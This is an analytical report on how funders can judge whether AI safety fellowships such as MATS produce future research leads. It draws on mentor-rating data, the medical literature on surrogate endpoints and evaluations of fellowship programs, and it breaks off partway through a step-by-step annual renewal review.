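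Some departures are good for everyone. A few months of full-time research is a reasonable way for fellows to find out that they don't like it or aren't suited to it, and a fellow who learns this early frees a place and a mentor's time for someone else. One MATS respondent said that the program had left them feeling out of place in the AI safety community, and wondered whether that was "maybe a realization for the better". A program could avoid such cases and raise its retention by admitting only people already committed to the field, but this might not add any researchers.

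A funder can learn more from where fellows went than from how many left the field. If 20 of 100 fellows have left and eight of them are researching other areas of machine learning, those eight could return in a few years with the experience to supervise others. If the eight are instead building more powerful models at an AI company, they could return too, but meanwhile the program has trained people for work that many of its funders consider dangerous.

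## Judgements by mentors, referees and reviewers

A mentor watches a fellow choose experiments, react to bad results and decide what to try next, none of which appears on a CV. People who have worked with a fellow might therefore be able to predict whether the fellow will lead research before there are any papers, grants or jobs to count. Employers in AI safety believe such people can predict this, but hardly anyone has tested whether they can.

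### What employers trust

In late 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS. They most trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or a calibrated reference, meaning an endorsement from someone whose standards they knew. These counted for more than credentials, interviews or even publications. They found ordinary academic references of little use because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

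Some people wanted mentors to give each fellow a structured evaluation at the end of the fellowship, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. Research taste is the ability to find promising directions and set priorities without constant guidance. A research lead needs it, but it's hard to judge from a first-author paper.

According to *Pearls of wisdom for aspiring physician-scientist residency applicants and program directors*, directors of research training for doctors rely heavily on the thesis adviser's letter, which is often the only part of an application that shows qualities such as resilience.

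The interviews show how employers choose people but not whether they choose well, because employers see how their hires turn out and rarely learn how the applicants they rejected would have done. A good reference also helps a fellow get a job with opportunities to lead, so references could look accurate even if the referees were guessing.

The interviewees said that a three-month project is often too short to tell independent researchers from people who do well under close supervision. A fellow who sees a mentor every week may never have to choose a direction alone, and some MATS mentors assign the topic. Some organisations also suggested four-week work trials, which would let them screen four or five times as many people. Four weeks might be long enough to see whether someone fits a particular team, but it would reveal even less about independence. The end of an extension is a better time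 to ask about independence, because mentors meet fellows less often by then.

Most technical organisations now prefer what MATS calls iterators, who run experiments quickly on an existing agenda. A majority of the interviewees expect people who create new agendas to become more valuable within two years, as AI does more of the execution. If they are right, a mentor who praises a fellow for running experiments quickly is praising a skill that may matter less by the time the fellow could lead. When a commenter asked whether anyone had checked the predictions in the 2024 version of MATS's report, MATS replied that it hadn't specifically done so.

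### One impression behind four ratings

MATS mentors rate fellows on domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and mission alignment (commitment to the program's purpose). The MATS selection analysis, whose standing is uncertain, includes these ratings for 370 fellows in programs 6 to 9. The table gives its results for the three programs in which the ratings could be compared with applications.

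| | Program 7 | Program 8 | Program 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the variation in the four ratings due to one common factor | 60% | 66% | 69% |
| R-squared when predicting ratings from applications | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| AUC of the coding test for predicting admission | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Rank correlation of the coding test with ratings | -0.11 | -0.18 | 0.02 |
| Rank correlation of research-plan scores with ratings | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
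| Rank correlation of research-plan scores with having published | 0.08 | -0.03 | 0.04 |

The first row comes from *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, which puts the figure for program 6 at 62%. If the four ratings were unrelated, the largest factor would account for only a little over 25%. The analyst attributes the difference to a halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression of a person affects their judgement of each quality. For example, a mentor impressed by a fellow's code might also score them highly on mission alignment.

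But some fellows may really be good at everything. To find out, MATS could have two people rate the same fellow independently. If one rater's score for domain skill correlates with the other's score for research execution, the two qualities probably do occur together. If the scores correlate only when they come from the same rater, the cause is probably a halo effect. The analysis averages the scores of fellows who had several ratings, so it can't make this comparison.

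The ratings aren't completely interchangeable either. A second factor accounts for another 21–23% of the variation, although the analyst's commentary gives its share as 10–15%.

None of the four ratings covers the ability to choose a direction, which matters more when the aim is to find research leads. In the winter of 2023–24, MATS did ask mentors about research taste, and the average score was 7.2 out of 10. A program that wants to forecast leadership should keep that question.

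### What applications and research plans add

*What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports in its summary that applications account for less than 25% of the differences in ratings, but its R-squared figures are higher than that for two of the three programs. R-squared is the share of the differences in ratings that a model accounts for, from 0 to 1.

Like the AUCs for publications, these figures are in-sample, so they overstate how well the model predicts. For the 57 fellows in program 7, chance alone would give an R-squared of about 0.09, so the observed 0.08 shows no predictive power. A standard correction for the number of features would lower the other two R-squared values to roughly 0.25 and 0.13.

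These numbers may be low because mentors learn things about fellows that no application could show, which would make their ratings valuable. Or the ratings may depend largely on the mentor and the luck of the project, in which case nothing could predict them well and they wouldn't predict much about fellows. Only comparing the ratings with fellows' later careers, or with a second rater's scores, could show which explanation is right.

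*Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that mentors in program 9 rated fellows slightly higher if they had a referee from an AI safety organisation, with an average of 7.65 compared with 7.31 for the others. But knowing where a referee worked did not help predict mentors' ratings beyond what application reviewers' scores already predicted. Nobody has tested whether what the referees wrote was accurate.

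Research plans were a weaker signal. *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* found almost no correlation between reviewers' scores for the plans and whether fellows later published. This is surprising because MATS uses the plans when it awards extensions, and fellows with extensions publish more, which should have produced some positive correlation on its own. With 76 to 100 fellows per program, a weak relationship could still exist, and fellows in program 9 had had little time to publish. A good plan might also predict leadership without predicting papers. Until someone tests that, a funder shouldn't treat a high plan score as a sign of a future lead.

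### Why a useful test can look useless

*Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that applicants' scores on a coding test predicted who got into MATS but not how mentors rated them afterwards. The analyst concludes that MATS should drop the test or give it less weight. The data don't fully support this, because MATS has ratings only for people it admitted.

When a program admits only high scorers, the remaining differences between their scores are small, and the correlation between the scores and later performance shrinks. Statisticians call this range restriction. If a program selects on the test alone, the correlation among those admitted is

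r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

where r is the correlation among all applicants and u is the spread of scores among those admitted, divided by the spread among all applicants. Suppose r is 0.5 and the program takes the top tenth. Then u is about 0.41 and r′ is only 0.23. With 70 fellows, a correlation that small could easily come out near zero.

MATS considers much more than the coding test, so its fellows' scores vary more than they would if it selected on the test alone. But selecting on several qualities can also distort the correlations between them. An applicant with a weak coding score gets in only if something else is impressive, such as a strong commitment to AI safety. Weaker programmers among the fellows will therefore tend to be more committed, even if the two qualities are unrelated among applicants. This may be why coding scores correlated negatively with mentors' ratings of mission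 alignment (-0.29, -0.33 and -0.14).

The coding test may still be useful for screening out applicants who would struggle. To find out, MATS would have to admit some low scorers at random and see how they did. But a funder deciding which existing fellows to support is choosing among people who were all admitted. The weak correlation within that group is the one that matters for this decision, so coding scores are no help.

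### Forecasts that MATS could now check

Halfway through the winter 2023–24 program, MATS asked mentors which outcomes each fellow was likely to be able to achieve in the next year "if they wanted to". Mentors assessed 56 fellows.

| Outcome | Fellows judged able to achieve it |
|---|---|
| A first-author paper at a top conference | 43 (77%) |
| A job offer from a safety team at an AI company | 23 (41%) |
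| Founding a new AI safety research organisation | 9 (16%) |

That year ended in early 2025, so MATS could score the forecasts now. The available data allow only a rough check. According to the MATS publication tracker, 65% of this program's fellows had published anything by spring 2026. That is less than the 77% that mentors forecast, even though the tracker covers an extra year and counts any paper in any author position. In the MATS alumni survey, seven of the ten respondents from this program reported a paper at a top conference, but those who chose to answer may not be typical.

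Mentors were therefore probably too optimistic about papers. But the question makes this hard to prove, because a fellow who never wrote a paper might still have been able to write one. The tracker also lists only 51 fellows for this program and may miss some papers.

The totals can't show whether mentors picked the right people. Suppose 30 of the 56 had a first-author paper at a top conference within the year. The table shows two ways this could have happened.

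| | Of the 43 judged able | Of the 13 others |
|---|---|---|
| Mentors could tell who would succeed | 29 (67%) | 1 (8%) |
| Mentors couldn't tell | 23 (53%) | 7 (54%) |

To find out which is closer to the truth, MATS would have to match each forecast to a person and look up their papers, job offers and organisations. It doesn't seem to have published such a comparison. The main findings in the overview, *MATS fellow selection*, don't include a test of mentors' ratings against later careers either. Comparing the ratings with publications would take little extra work, because the analyst had already linked research-plan scores to both the ratings and the publication tracker, but testing the ratings against research leadership would take longer.

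### Committees and panels in other sciences

The largest comparable study, *Admissions to MD-PhD programs* (Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues, 2025), looked at programs that train doctors to do research. It used records of 4,659 alumni to test whether grades, admission-test scores, time off after college and other facts about applicants predicted their careers. The researchers built each model on 70% of the alumni and tested it on the rest, which avoids the flaw in the MATS models. The MD-PhD models failed to predict who would work in a research-oriented workplace or spend at least half their time on research.

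A smaller dataset from two medical schools included the admissions committee's overall score, which took account of interviews. Adding this score didn't help predict which of 593 students would drop out. For the 255 who had finished all their training, the score, the applicants' other details and their PhD publications together failed to predict where they worked.

A committee could be good at spotting future leaders and still fail this test. Everyone in the study had been admitted, and Brass and colleagues suggest that the range of committee scores may have been too narrow. The study also defined success so broadly that about 80% of the alumni worked in places that counted, and most of them presumably didn't run a research group.

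The alumni records showed no relationship between the length of an applicant's time out and a long-term commitment to research, although 57% of program directors in an earlier survey thought that the length definitely or probably predicted it.

Fellowship panels have done somewhat better. Bornmann, Wallon and Ledin (2008), in *Does the Committee Peer Review Select the Best Applicants for Funding?*, followed 668 people who applied for EMBO's postdoctoral fellowship in 1998. The 130 winners later published 31% more papers than the other applicants, and their papers received 22% more citations. The panel may have chosen well, but the fellowship may also have helped the winners.

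An award counted as a mistake if the winner's later h-index was no higher than the median rejected applicant's. A rejection counted as a mistake if the person's later h-index was at least as high as the median winner's. By these definitions, 37% of awards and 48% of rejections were mistakes. If the panel had chosen at random, at least half of the awards and half of the rejections would have been mistakes, so the panel did better than chance, but not by much. The figures were lower for EMBO's program for young group leaders, at 26% and 32%, probably because its applicants had longer records. AI safety fellows usually have shorter records than applicants to either program.

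A panel can also look worse if someone checks its choices too soon. When Bornmann, Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar (2009), in *A Meta-evaluation of Scientific Research Proposals*, counted only papers from the three years after application, the error rates for the same postdoctoral fellowship rose to 56% and 52%. Some of the increase probably comes from ties, which are more common when everyone has few papers.

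They also compared the winners with the 130 rejected applicants whose earlier papers had been cited most. Over the next three years, the two groups' papers received similar numbers of citations, averaging 171 for the winners and 179 for the others. They concluded that panels are good at removing weak applicants but less good at ranking the strong ones. The MATS analyst similarly calls fine distinctions within the top fifth of applications "largely guesswork".

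Other evidence on fellowship panels is thin. Bornmann and Daniel found that about a third of awards and a third of rejections were mistakes at another foundation, the Boehringer Ingelheim Fonds. But they judged applicants by papers written before the applications, so the study didn't test whether the panel could predict later performance. In *Early career grants, performance, and careers*, Van den Besselaar and Sandström (2015) noted that researchers had hardly investigated whether winners of career grants later perform as well as funders expect.

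### People who have worked with the candidate

Mentors might judge better than panels, which mostly assess people they don't know. *Predictors of Student Productivity in Biomedical Graduate School Applications* (Hall, O'Connell and Cook, 2017) compared PhD students at the University of North Carolina who published several first-author papers with those who published none. Recommenders had given significantly higher ratings to the students who later published. The GRE, a standard admission test, was a particularly poor predictor. Hall and colleagues concluded that previous mentors' assessments are more likely to identify students who will succeed in research.

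This is the best support for what AI safety employers believe, but it is about papers written during a PhD, not leadership. Recommendation letters have also been weaker predictors elsewhere. NeoAcademic's *Do Recommendation Letters Actually Tell Us Anything Useful?* (2014), a blog post about a meta-analysis by Kuncel, Kochevar and Ones, reports that letters only weakly predict how students do in college and graduate school. It adds that what a letter says may depend more on the writer's personality than on the candidate's ability.

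Averaging several people's judgements reduces the influence of any single writer. Haining Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, tested this on 10,625 papers that the machine learning conference ICLR had rejected. Ranking them by reviewers' average score picked out papers that were later cited more, while favouring papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer did about as well as a lottery. When the number of papers selected was 10% of the number the conference had accepted, those chosen by average score were 7.75 percentile points ahead in citations.

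A mentor who has worked with a fellow for three months may know things that nobody else does, including the reviewers of the fellow's papers. But if one mentor is thrilled and two other people who worked with the fellow are not, a funder should ask the mentor for specific examples before relying on the praise.

### A usable mentor form

A program could collect much better judgements with a form that takes a mentor perhaps 20 minutes per fellow. The mentor, the research manager and any co-mentor should each complete it before they discuss the fellow. The table gives sample questions.

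| Purpose | Question |
|---|---|
| Choice of direction | Who chose the research question, and which alternatives did the fellow consider? |
| Independence | Describe a time when the fellow changed the plan without being told to. What happened? |
| Responsibility for others | Whose work did the fellow direct, and how well did it go? |
| Comparison | Which of these five past fellows was most similar at the same stage, and which were stronger? |
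| Short forecast | What is the chance that by 31 December 2027 the fellow will have a first-author paper without you as an author? |
| Long forecast | What is the chance that by 31 December 2030 the fellow will have spent six months as a research lead? |

The form should define a research lead and allow "I didn't see this" as an answer. To reduce the halo effect, a mentor with several fellows should answer one question for all of them before moving to the next. Asking for an example also makes it harder to turn a general good impression into six high scores.

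Comparing fellows with named people helps because mentors use number scales differently. In the winter of 2023–24, mentors at leading AI companies gave their fellows an average of 7.3 out of 10 for commitment to AI safety, while other mentors gave 8.0. MATS thought the company mentors were probably both stricter and working with less committed fellows, but it couldn't separate the two effects using the scores. That would have been easier if both groups had compared their fellows with the same few people. Many mentors now have only one or two fellows, so the program may have to suggest past fellows whom several mentors know for comparison, and it should keep their names private.

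If mentors, referees and reviewers give probabilities with dates, the program can later check whose forecasts were accurate. One simple measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. For example, if a mentor gives one fellow a 60% chance of becoming a research lead and nine others 5% each, and exactly one of the ten becomes a lead, the mentor scores about 0.02 if it is the fellow given 60% and about 0.13 if it is one of the others.

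| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The mentor's, if the 60% fellow becomes the lead | 0.018 |
| 10% for everyone | 0.090 |
| The mentor's, if one of the 5% fellows becomes the lead | 0.128 |

The mentor has to score better than the middle row, which requires no knowledge of the fellows. Ten forecasts are far too few to judge one mentor, so a program should pool them across mentors and cohorts. The short-term forecasts will show within about a year whether mentors are generally too optimistic, but only the long-term ones test whether mentors can recognise future leads.

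A mentor who knows that employers will read the form has a reason to be generous, as professors do in their recommendation letters. The program could give employers the written examples and keep the probabilities private until the forecast dates have passed. It should also collect the forecasts before deciding on extensions and record who gets one, because an extension may improve a fellow's chances. A second form at the end of the extension would show whether the mentor's opinion changed once the fellow was working more independently.

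## Whether a better indicator means a better program

If an early indicator, such as mentors' forecasts, helps distinguish future research leads from other fellows, it is useful for choosing whom to support next. But using it to judge the program requires much stronger evidence.

### Choosing fellows with an imperfect sign

Take 100 fellows, 10 of whom will become research leads. An indicator flags 7 of those 10, and 23 of the other 90.

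| | Will lead | Won't lead | Share who will lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 7 | 23 | 23% |
| Not flagged | 3 | 67 | 4% |
| Everyone | 10 | 90 | 10% |

The flag's AUC is 0.72, slightly higher than the AUC for last-author papers in Michelson's data. Flagged fellows are more than twice as likely to lead as unflagged fellows, but 23 of the 30 flagged won't lead.

The flag is most useful when a funder has a fixed number of places to fill. Say it has 30 grants of $94,000, the cost of a six-month MATS extension. A lottery would fund three future leads on average, while giving the grants to the flagged fellows would fund seven. The cost per future lead would fall from $940,000 to about $400,000. But the flag is a poor reason to rule anyone out permanently, because three of the ten future leads don't have it. A funder could keep a few grants for unflagged fellows who look promising for other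 reasons.

The forecast works whatever the flag reflects, as long as next year's flagged fellows resemble this year's.

### When the number of flags goes up

Suppose the next cohort has 45 flagged fellows out of 100. At the same rates, it would produce about 13 research leads instead of 10. The program may have taught its fellows better, admitted stronger applicants who would have become research leads anyway, or made the flag easier to get. In that last case, there will still be 10 leads. A funder who only counts flags can't tell which of these happened.

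Medical researchers have the same problem, because they often want to judge a treatment before they know how long patients live. After a heart attack, people with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats. In a trial of patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, 63 of the 755 who took flecainide or encainide died over an average of 10 months, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo, according to Journal Watch. Although the extra beats predicted death, suppressing them with these drugs more than doubled the death rate.

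### What medicine requires of an early measure

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition of a surrogate. If a treatment has no effect on the true outcome, a test using the surrogate should reach the same conclusion, and if it has an effect, the surrogate should reflect it. In practice this involves two main conditions:

- The early measure predicts the outcome.
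- Once we know someone's early measure, knowing which treatment they had tells us nothing more about their outcome.

Studies of papers, grants and mentors' ratings mostly test the first condition. The second is much harder to meet, because it requires that two people with the same papers, grants and supervising experience have the same chance of becoming research leads, even if only one was a fellow. This condition fails if the fellowship provides something the indicators miss, such as contacts, or if it helps fellows publish papers without giving them the ability that papers usually reflect.

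Prentice also points out that a surrogate works only for particular treatments. Smoking habits can stand in for lung cancer when researchers compare anti-smoking education programs, but not when they compare drugs meant to prevent lung cancer. Similarly, counting first-author papers might be a fair way to compare two methods of teaching fellows to run experiments, but not to compare a program that writes up fellows' results for them with one that doesn't.

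An indicator can meet formal criteria and still mislead. *Criteria for surrogate end points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007) describes a "surrogate paradox", in which a treatment improves the early measure, and improving that measure helps the outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. In a hypothetical example, a program starts to require a paper from its fellows, and some respond by choosing small, safe projects from their mentor's list.

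| Per 100 fellows | Publish | Publishers who lead | Others who lead | Total leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows choose freely | 40 | 15% | 5% | 9 |
| Program requires a paper | 75 | 8% | 4% | 7 |

Even if a paper helps a fellow's career under either policy, the program produces two fewer research leads with the requirement, because fellows get less practice at choosing a direction. A funder who tracked only papers would see them nearly double and might renew the program as a result.

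The statistician Tyler VanderWeele suggested three questions for spotting this danger, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* summarises. They translate easily to fellowships:

- Could the program harm fellows' prospects in a way that the indicator misses? Lost practice at choosing projects would be an example.
- Could something else explain why the indicator and leadership go together? Ambitious people may both publish more and lead more.
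- Could the program improve the indicator for one group of people when it matters only for another? Help with writing might mostly produce papers for engineers who don't want to lead, while the future leads would have published anyway.

### Predicting patients and judging treatments

*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) shows how much the two uses of an indicator can differ. Some breast cancer patients have drug treatment before surgery. Those with no detectable invasive cancer after the treatment later relapsed or died at less than half the rate of the others (a hazard ratio of 0.44), so the early response predicts a patient's outcome well.

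But across 12 trials with almost 12,000 patients, early response was nearly useless for comparing treatments. Treatments' effects on the early response rate explained about 3% of the variation in their effects on relapses and deaths. The 95% interval ran up to 25%, so the relationship may be a little stronger, but it is clearly weak.

Other early measures do better. In trials of drugs for HER2-positive breast cancer, treatments' effects on survival without a relapse accounted for 85% of the variation in their effects on overall survival. But good surrogates can become less reliable. In one set of advanced colorectal cancer trials, treatments' effects on the time before the disease got worse accounted for 98% of the variation in their effects on overall survival, compared with 46% in a later set. Buyse and colleagues think this may be because doctors gained more treatments to try after the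 first one failed.

Perhaps the most important reason for the gap, in their view, is that doctors act on the early measure. They may treat a patient more aggressively after a poor response, which can make up for a weaker first treatment. Similarly, if research managers give extra help to fellows without a paper, a cohort with few early papers may produce as many leads as any other.

To test an AI safety indicator in the same way, researchers would need data from perhaps a dozen programs, each with a comparison group and at least five years of follow-up. Nobody seems to have published such data for even one program.

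### Combining several measures into a surrogate index

Using several early measures can reduce the risk of being misled by one. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine them. Researchers first estimate how the outcome depends on the early measures in a past group whose outcomes they know. They then use this relationship to predict outcomes for people in a new program and for a comparison group. The difference between the two average predictions is the program's estimated effect.

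The method requires three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness:** after adjusting for their recorded backgrounds, the participants and the comparison group had the same prospects before the program.
- **Surrogacy:** among people with the same early measures and background, taking part in the program says nothing more about the outcome. This is Prentice's second condition.
- **Comparability:** people with the same early measures and background have the same prospects in the new group as in the older one.

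Together, surrogacy and comparability mean that

E[Y | S, X, W, new] = E[Y | S, X, old]

Y is 1 if someone becomes a research lead and 0 if not, so E[Y] is the probability that they do. S is their early measures, X is their background before the program, and W is whether they took part. If surrogacy holds, we can leave out W, and if comparability holds, we can use the old group's results for the new one.

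In this invented example, 30% of past fellows who had supervised others and had a first-author paper became leads, compared with 10% of those with only the paper and 3% of those with neither. A new cohort has 40 fellows. The last two columns show what happens if the program gives a first-author paper to everyone who lacks one, for example by handing them a nearly finished project.

| | Chance of leading | Fellows | Predicted leads | Fellows after the handout | Predicted leads |
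|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised others and has a paper | 30% | 8 | 2.4 | 8 | 2.4 |
| Paper only | 10% | 16 | 1.6 | 32 | 3.2 |
| Neither | 3% | 16 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 40 | 4.5 | 40 | 5.6 |

The prediction rises by 25%, though nobody has become more able. If the handout doesn't change anyone's prospects, about 2.1 of the 32 fellows with only a paper (6.5%) will become leads, and the cohort's true total will still be 4.5.

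The handout violates surrogacy because a fellow with a paper from this program is now less likely to lead than someone with a paper from elsewhere. Participation therefore helps predict the outcome even when we know whether someone has a paper. The 10% rate from past fellows, who earned their papers, no longer applies, so the handout also violates comparability.

Athey and colleagues give a similar example from advertising. People who click on an informative advert are more likely to buy the product, but clickbait can raise clicks without raising sales. They suggest also measuring how long people stay on the website. Questioning fellows about their papers would serve the same purpose.

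### How well the index worked for job training

Athey and colleagues tested their method on a job-training program for welfare recipients in Riverside, California. A randomised trial had followed 5,445 people for nine years and found that the program raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set aside the long-term results and used records from three other places in California to predict them. With only the first six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare payments, the method predicted a rise of 6.1 points.

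Assuming that the early gain would last gave a much worse estimate, 11.7 points, because the program's effect faded over time. A fellowship's effect could fade too. Fellows may have more papers than rejected applicants after a year, but the rejected applicants may catch up by year five.

The job-training result is encouraging, but the method had some advantages there that it wouldn't have in AI safety. Early employment is an early version of the outcome itself. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which covers how companies use such methods, uses the term "autosurrogate" for an early effect on a measure when it stands in for the later effect on the same measure. Supervising someone after 18 months is close to an autosurrogate for being a research lead, while a first-author paper is a different kind of achievement.

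AI safety also has very few past fellows to estimate the relationship from. If the 30% in the example came from six leads among 20 alumni, its 95% interval would run from about 12% to 54%. The predicted number of leads among the eight fellows in the top row could then be anywhere from one to four.

Even with thousands of people, the result depended heavily on the assumptions. Without assuming surrogacy, Athey and colleagues could only use six quarters of data to place the program's effect between -18.6 and +12.4 percentage points. The comparability assumption failed a formal test, although the prediction was close to the truth. Athey and colleagues recommend building a library of indices that have worked across several studies. Fellowships could start by recording the same early measures and sharing anonymised results.

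An unrecorded trait such as drive is a particular problem for the index if it affects both the early measures and the outcome. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a modified method for this case, but a funder would still need data on long-term outcomes.

### How selection can look like training

A program that teaches nothing can still have excellent indicators. Imagine one that picks the 100 strongest of 2,000 applicants, gives them desks for three months and leaves them alone. Many will publish, win grants and start supervising, and those who do will become research leads more often than the others, because ability helps with leading as well as with the earlier achievements. If the program becomes better known and attracts stronger applicants every year, its indicators will keep improving.

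Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the F32 fellowship's effect from the effect of selecting stronger applicants in *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training*. They studied 27,580 people who applied between 1996 and 2008. Of the winners, 19.2% later got an R01 or equivalent grant, compared with 8.8% of the other applicants, a gap of 10.4 percentage points. After they dropped the applications with the worst scores and the institutes with too few applicants, the gap was 8.2 points. When they also compared people with similar review scores and backgrounds, they estimated that the fellowship itself added 2.6 to 4.6 points.

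So selection probably explains most of the original gap. Even the smaller estimate may be too high, because NIH staff read the full applications and may have noticed strengths that the scores didn't reflect. The researchers argue that such differences are small among applicants this similar.

They had considered comparing applicants just above and just below a cutoff, as Bol and colleagues did in the Netherlands, but found no reliable cutoff because about one in eight funding decisions went against the ranking by score. A fellowship that lets mentors choose their own fellows would also lack a reliable cutoff.

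Part of the fellowship's effect may also come from its name on a CV. If universities prefer F32 holders, the award can help one person get a job that would otherwise have gone to someone equally good. A prestigious AI safety fellowship could similarly raise its alumni's chances of becoming research leads without increasing the number of leads in the field.

Measuring how much fellows improve doesn't remove the effect of selection. Suppose one researcher goes from four papers to eight and another from two to four. Both doubled their output, but the first gained four papers and the second gained two. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* reports a similar pattern in medical research. Russian grant winners improved no more than rejected applicants. Pooling the data with studies from four other countries showed a small gain, which the paper attributes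 to already productive scientists maturing rather than to the money.

A comparison group is the best way to separate the two explanations. The table gives the main options for a fellowship.

| Comparison group | Why it helps | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Borderline applicants who lose a lottery for a place | Only chance separates them from the winners | The result may not apply to the strongest applicants |
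| Applicants who narrowly missed a place | They wanted to join and looked similar to reviewers | Reviewers may have seen a real difference |
| Applicants who declined an offer | The program thought them good enough | Many may have had better options |
| Fellows from another program | They had similar support | It compares two programs and can't show whether either beats having no fellowship |
| Earlier cohorts | The program already has their records | The job market, funding and applicants have changed |

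A lottery is the most convincing option but requires many participants. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10% in the share who become research leads, a program would need about 435 applicants admitted by lottery and another 435 turned away by it. If it filled 20 places by lottery in each of three cohorts a year, it would need more than seven years to admit that many, and then several more to see who became research leads.

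Several programs could run a lottery together and learn much sooner whether attending raises early indicators. The lottery would satisfy the unconfoundedness assumption, but the programs would still have to assume surrogacy and comparability to predict leadership from the result.

In the meantime, a program can send rejected applicants the same survey it sends alumni. The program should ask whether they joined another fellowship. Otherwise, it may be comparing its own training with another program's while assuming that the rejected applicants had none.

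### A career program with a comparison group

The University of Michigan's KL2 program gives early-career medical faculty two years of research funding, a team of mentors, and 50–75% of their working time for research. *A Quasiexperimental Evaluation of a Clinical Research Training Program* (2023) tests whether its scholars got a first R01 sooner than similar colleagues.

The evaluators couldn't assign people at random, so they used propensity score matching. They used each person's age, award year, and the number and value of their earlier federal grants to estimate their chance of receiving a KL2, then compared people with similar chances. The comparison group was just over 200 Michigan faculty with a K23 or K08, NIH career awards that offer similar support for four or five years. The comparison faculty had won more earlier grants before matching, but afterwards the groups didn't differ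 significantly on any of the matched characteristics.

Seven of the 43 KL2 scholars (16.3%) won an R01, and they were about as likely to win one as the comparison group. Their wait appeared to be about half as long, but the 95% interval for the coefficient ran from -17.162 to 0.007, which covers a range from practically no wait to no difference. The evaluators accept that the effect could be negligible but still conclude that the program shortened the wait. With only seven winners, the data don't justify that conclusion.

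The difference in waiting times has other possible explanations. A KL2 runs out after two years, so its holders may have had to apply for their next grant earlier. The evaluators also followed people for different lengths of time and had no full measure of how much each person wanted a research career. In one passage they describe the wait as starting with the first K23 or K08. If they used that date for scholars who had a KL2 first, they left out part of those scholars' wait.

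The program's other indicators looked strong. In 2016, about 97% of 150 responses to feedback surveys said that its seminars had helped the scholars' research. All 29 scholars who had graduated since 2012 were still active in research in 2019. Neither figure had a comparison group. A funder who saw only these figures would not have known that KL2 scholars were no more likely to win an R01 than people with other awards. The study can't show whether the program was better than no award, because everyone in its comparison group had an award.

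If the shorter wait is real, the program may have helped people become independent sooner without increasing how many eventually did. An AI safety funder who thinks the next few years are especially important might still pay for that. But the funder should understand that it is paying for speed, because the number of research leads after three years would rise even if the number after ten years stayed the same.

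### When finding talent is enough

A funder might reply that it doesn't matter whether a fellowship teaches its fellows anything. If future research leads reliably pass through MATS, the funder can find them there and support them. Finding talented people is valuable, and an employer with one job to fill doesn't need to know where a candidate's ability came from.

But the program must still have caused the discovery. If employers would have hired the same people without it, the funder has paid to identify people who would have been found anyway. The reply is stronger for fellows whom employers tend to overlook, such as someone without a PhD who lives far from any AI safety organisation, than for someone finishing a PhD in a famous machine learning group.

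The fellowship must also reveal more than the application did. Suppose a funder can support 30 of 100 fellows, and 10 of the 100 will become leads. The funder would pick five of those 10 using only the applications, and seven using the mentors' judgements from the fellowship as well. The fellowship would then have helped the funder find two more leads. MATS spends $27,000 per fellow on stipends and computing in the main program. At that rate, 100 fellows would cost $2.7 million, or $1.35 million per additional lead found, before paying any staff. Short work trials might find those leads for less.

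A program can measure how well it helps identify future research leads, even without a comparison group. Before each cohort starts, reviewers who have seen only the applications should estimate each fellow's chance of becoming a lead. Mentors should make the same estimate when the fellowship ends. Years later, the program can check which forecasts were more accurate. If the mentors did no better than the reviewers, the fellowship didn't help identify future leads, although it may still have trained them.

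The reply is weakest when a program wants to expand. A program that only finds talent will probably take the most promising applicants first, so doubling its places won't double the future leads it finds. A program that trains people could gain more from the extra places, if it can find enough good mentors. A funder considering an expansion therefore needs evidence about the fellows who would fill the new places, because the success of those already admitted is a poor guide to how they will do.

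## An annual renewal review, step by step

A funder who decides each year whether to renew a fellowship can follow seven steps. The first review takes the longest because later ones reuse its definitions and records. The arithmetic is shown for an invented program with three cohorts of 40 fellows. Cohort A started three years ago, cohort B two years ago and cohort C one year ago. The program costs $60,000 per fellow, or $2.4 million per cohort.

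### Step 1: Fix the outcome and its date

The funder and the program should write down what they will count before anyone looks at how the fellows are doing. Otherwise they may settle on whichever definition makes this year's numbers look best. In the invented program, a fellow counts if they complete six months as a research lead within five years of starting the fellowship.

The invented program uses a five-year deadline and takes an interim count at three years. A three-year deadline would give an answer sooner, but it would favour people who were nearly ready to lead when they arrived. A ten-year deadline would miss hardly anyone, but the program might have changed so much by then that the answer no longer applied.

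To test the definition, two people can classify the same ten alumni independently. If they disagree about three of them, the wording is too vague. They should also keep a record of difficult cases and how they decided them, because standards drift. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, used to score how much it had improved people's careers. According to its *Our mistakes*, staff let the standard for a score of 10 rise during 2018, and that year's count was about 20% too low.

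### Step 2: Choose a few indicators for each age

The invented program uses mentors' forecasts at first, then papers that fellows wrote without their mentor on questions they chose themselves, and finally supervision and money to hire:

| | Cohort A | Cohort B | Cohort C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leads by year 3, as mentors forecast at month 3 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Fellows with a paper of their own direction by month 18 | 9 | 12 | Too early |
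| Fellows who supervise others or can hire by month 36 | 8 | Too early | Too early |

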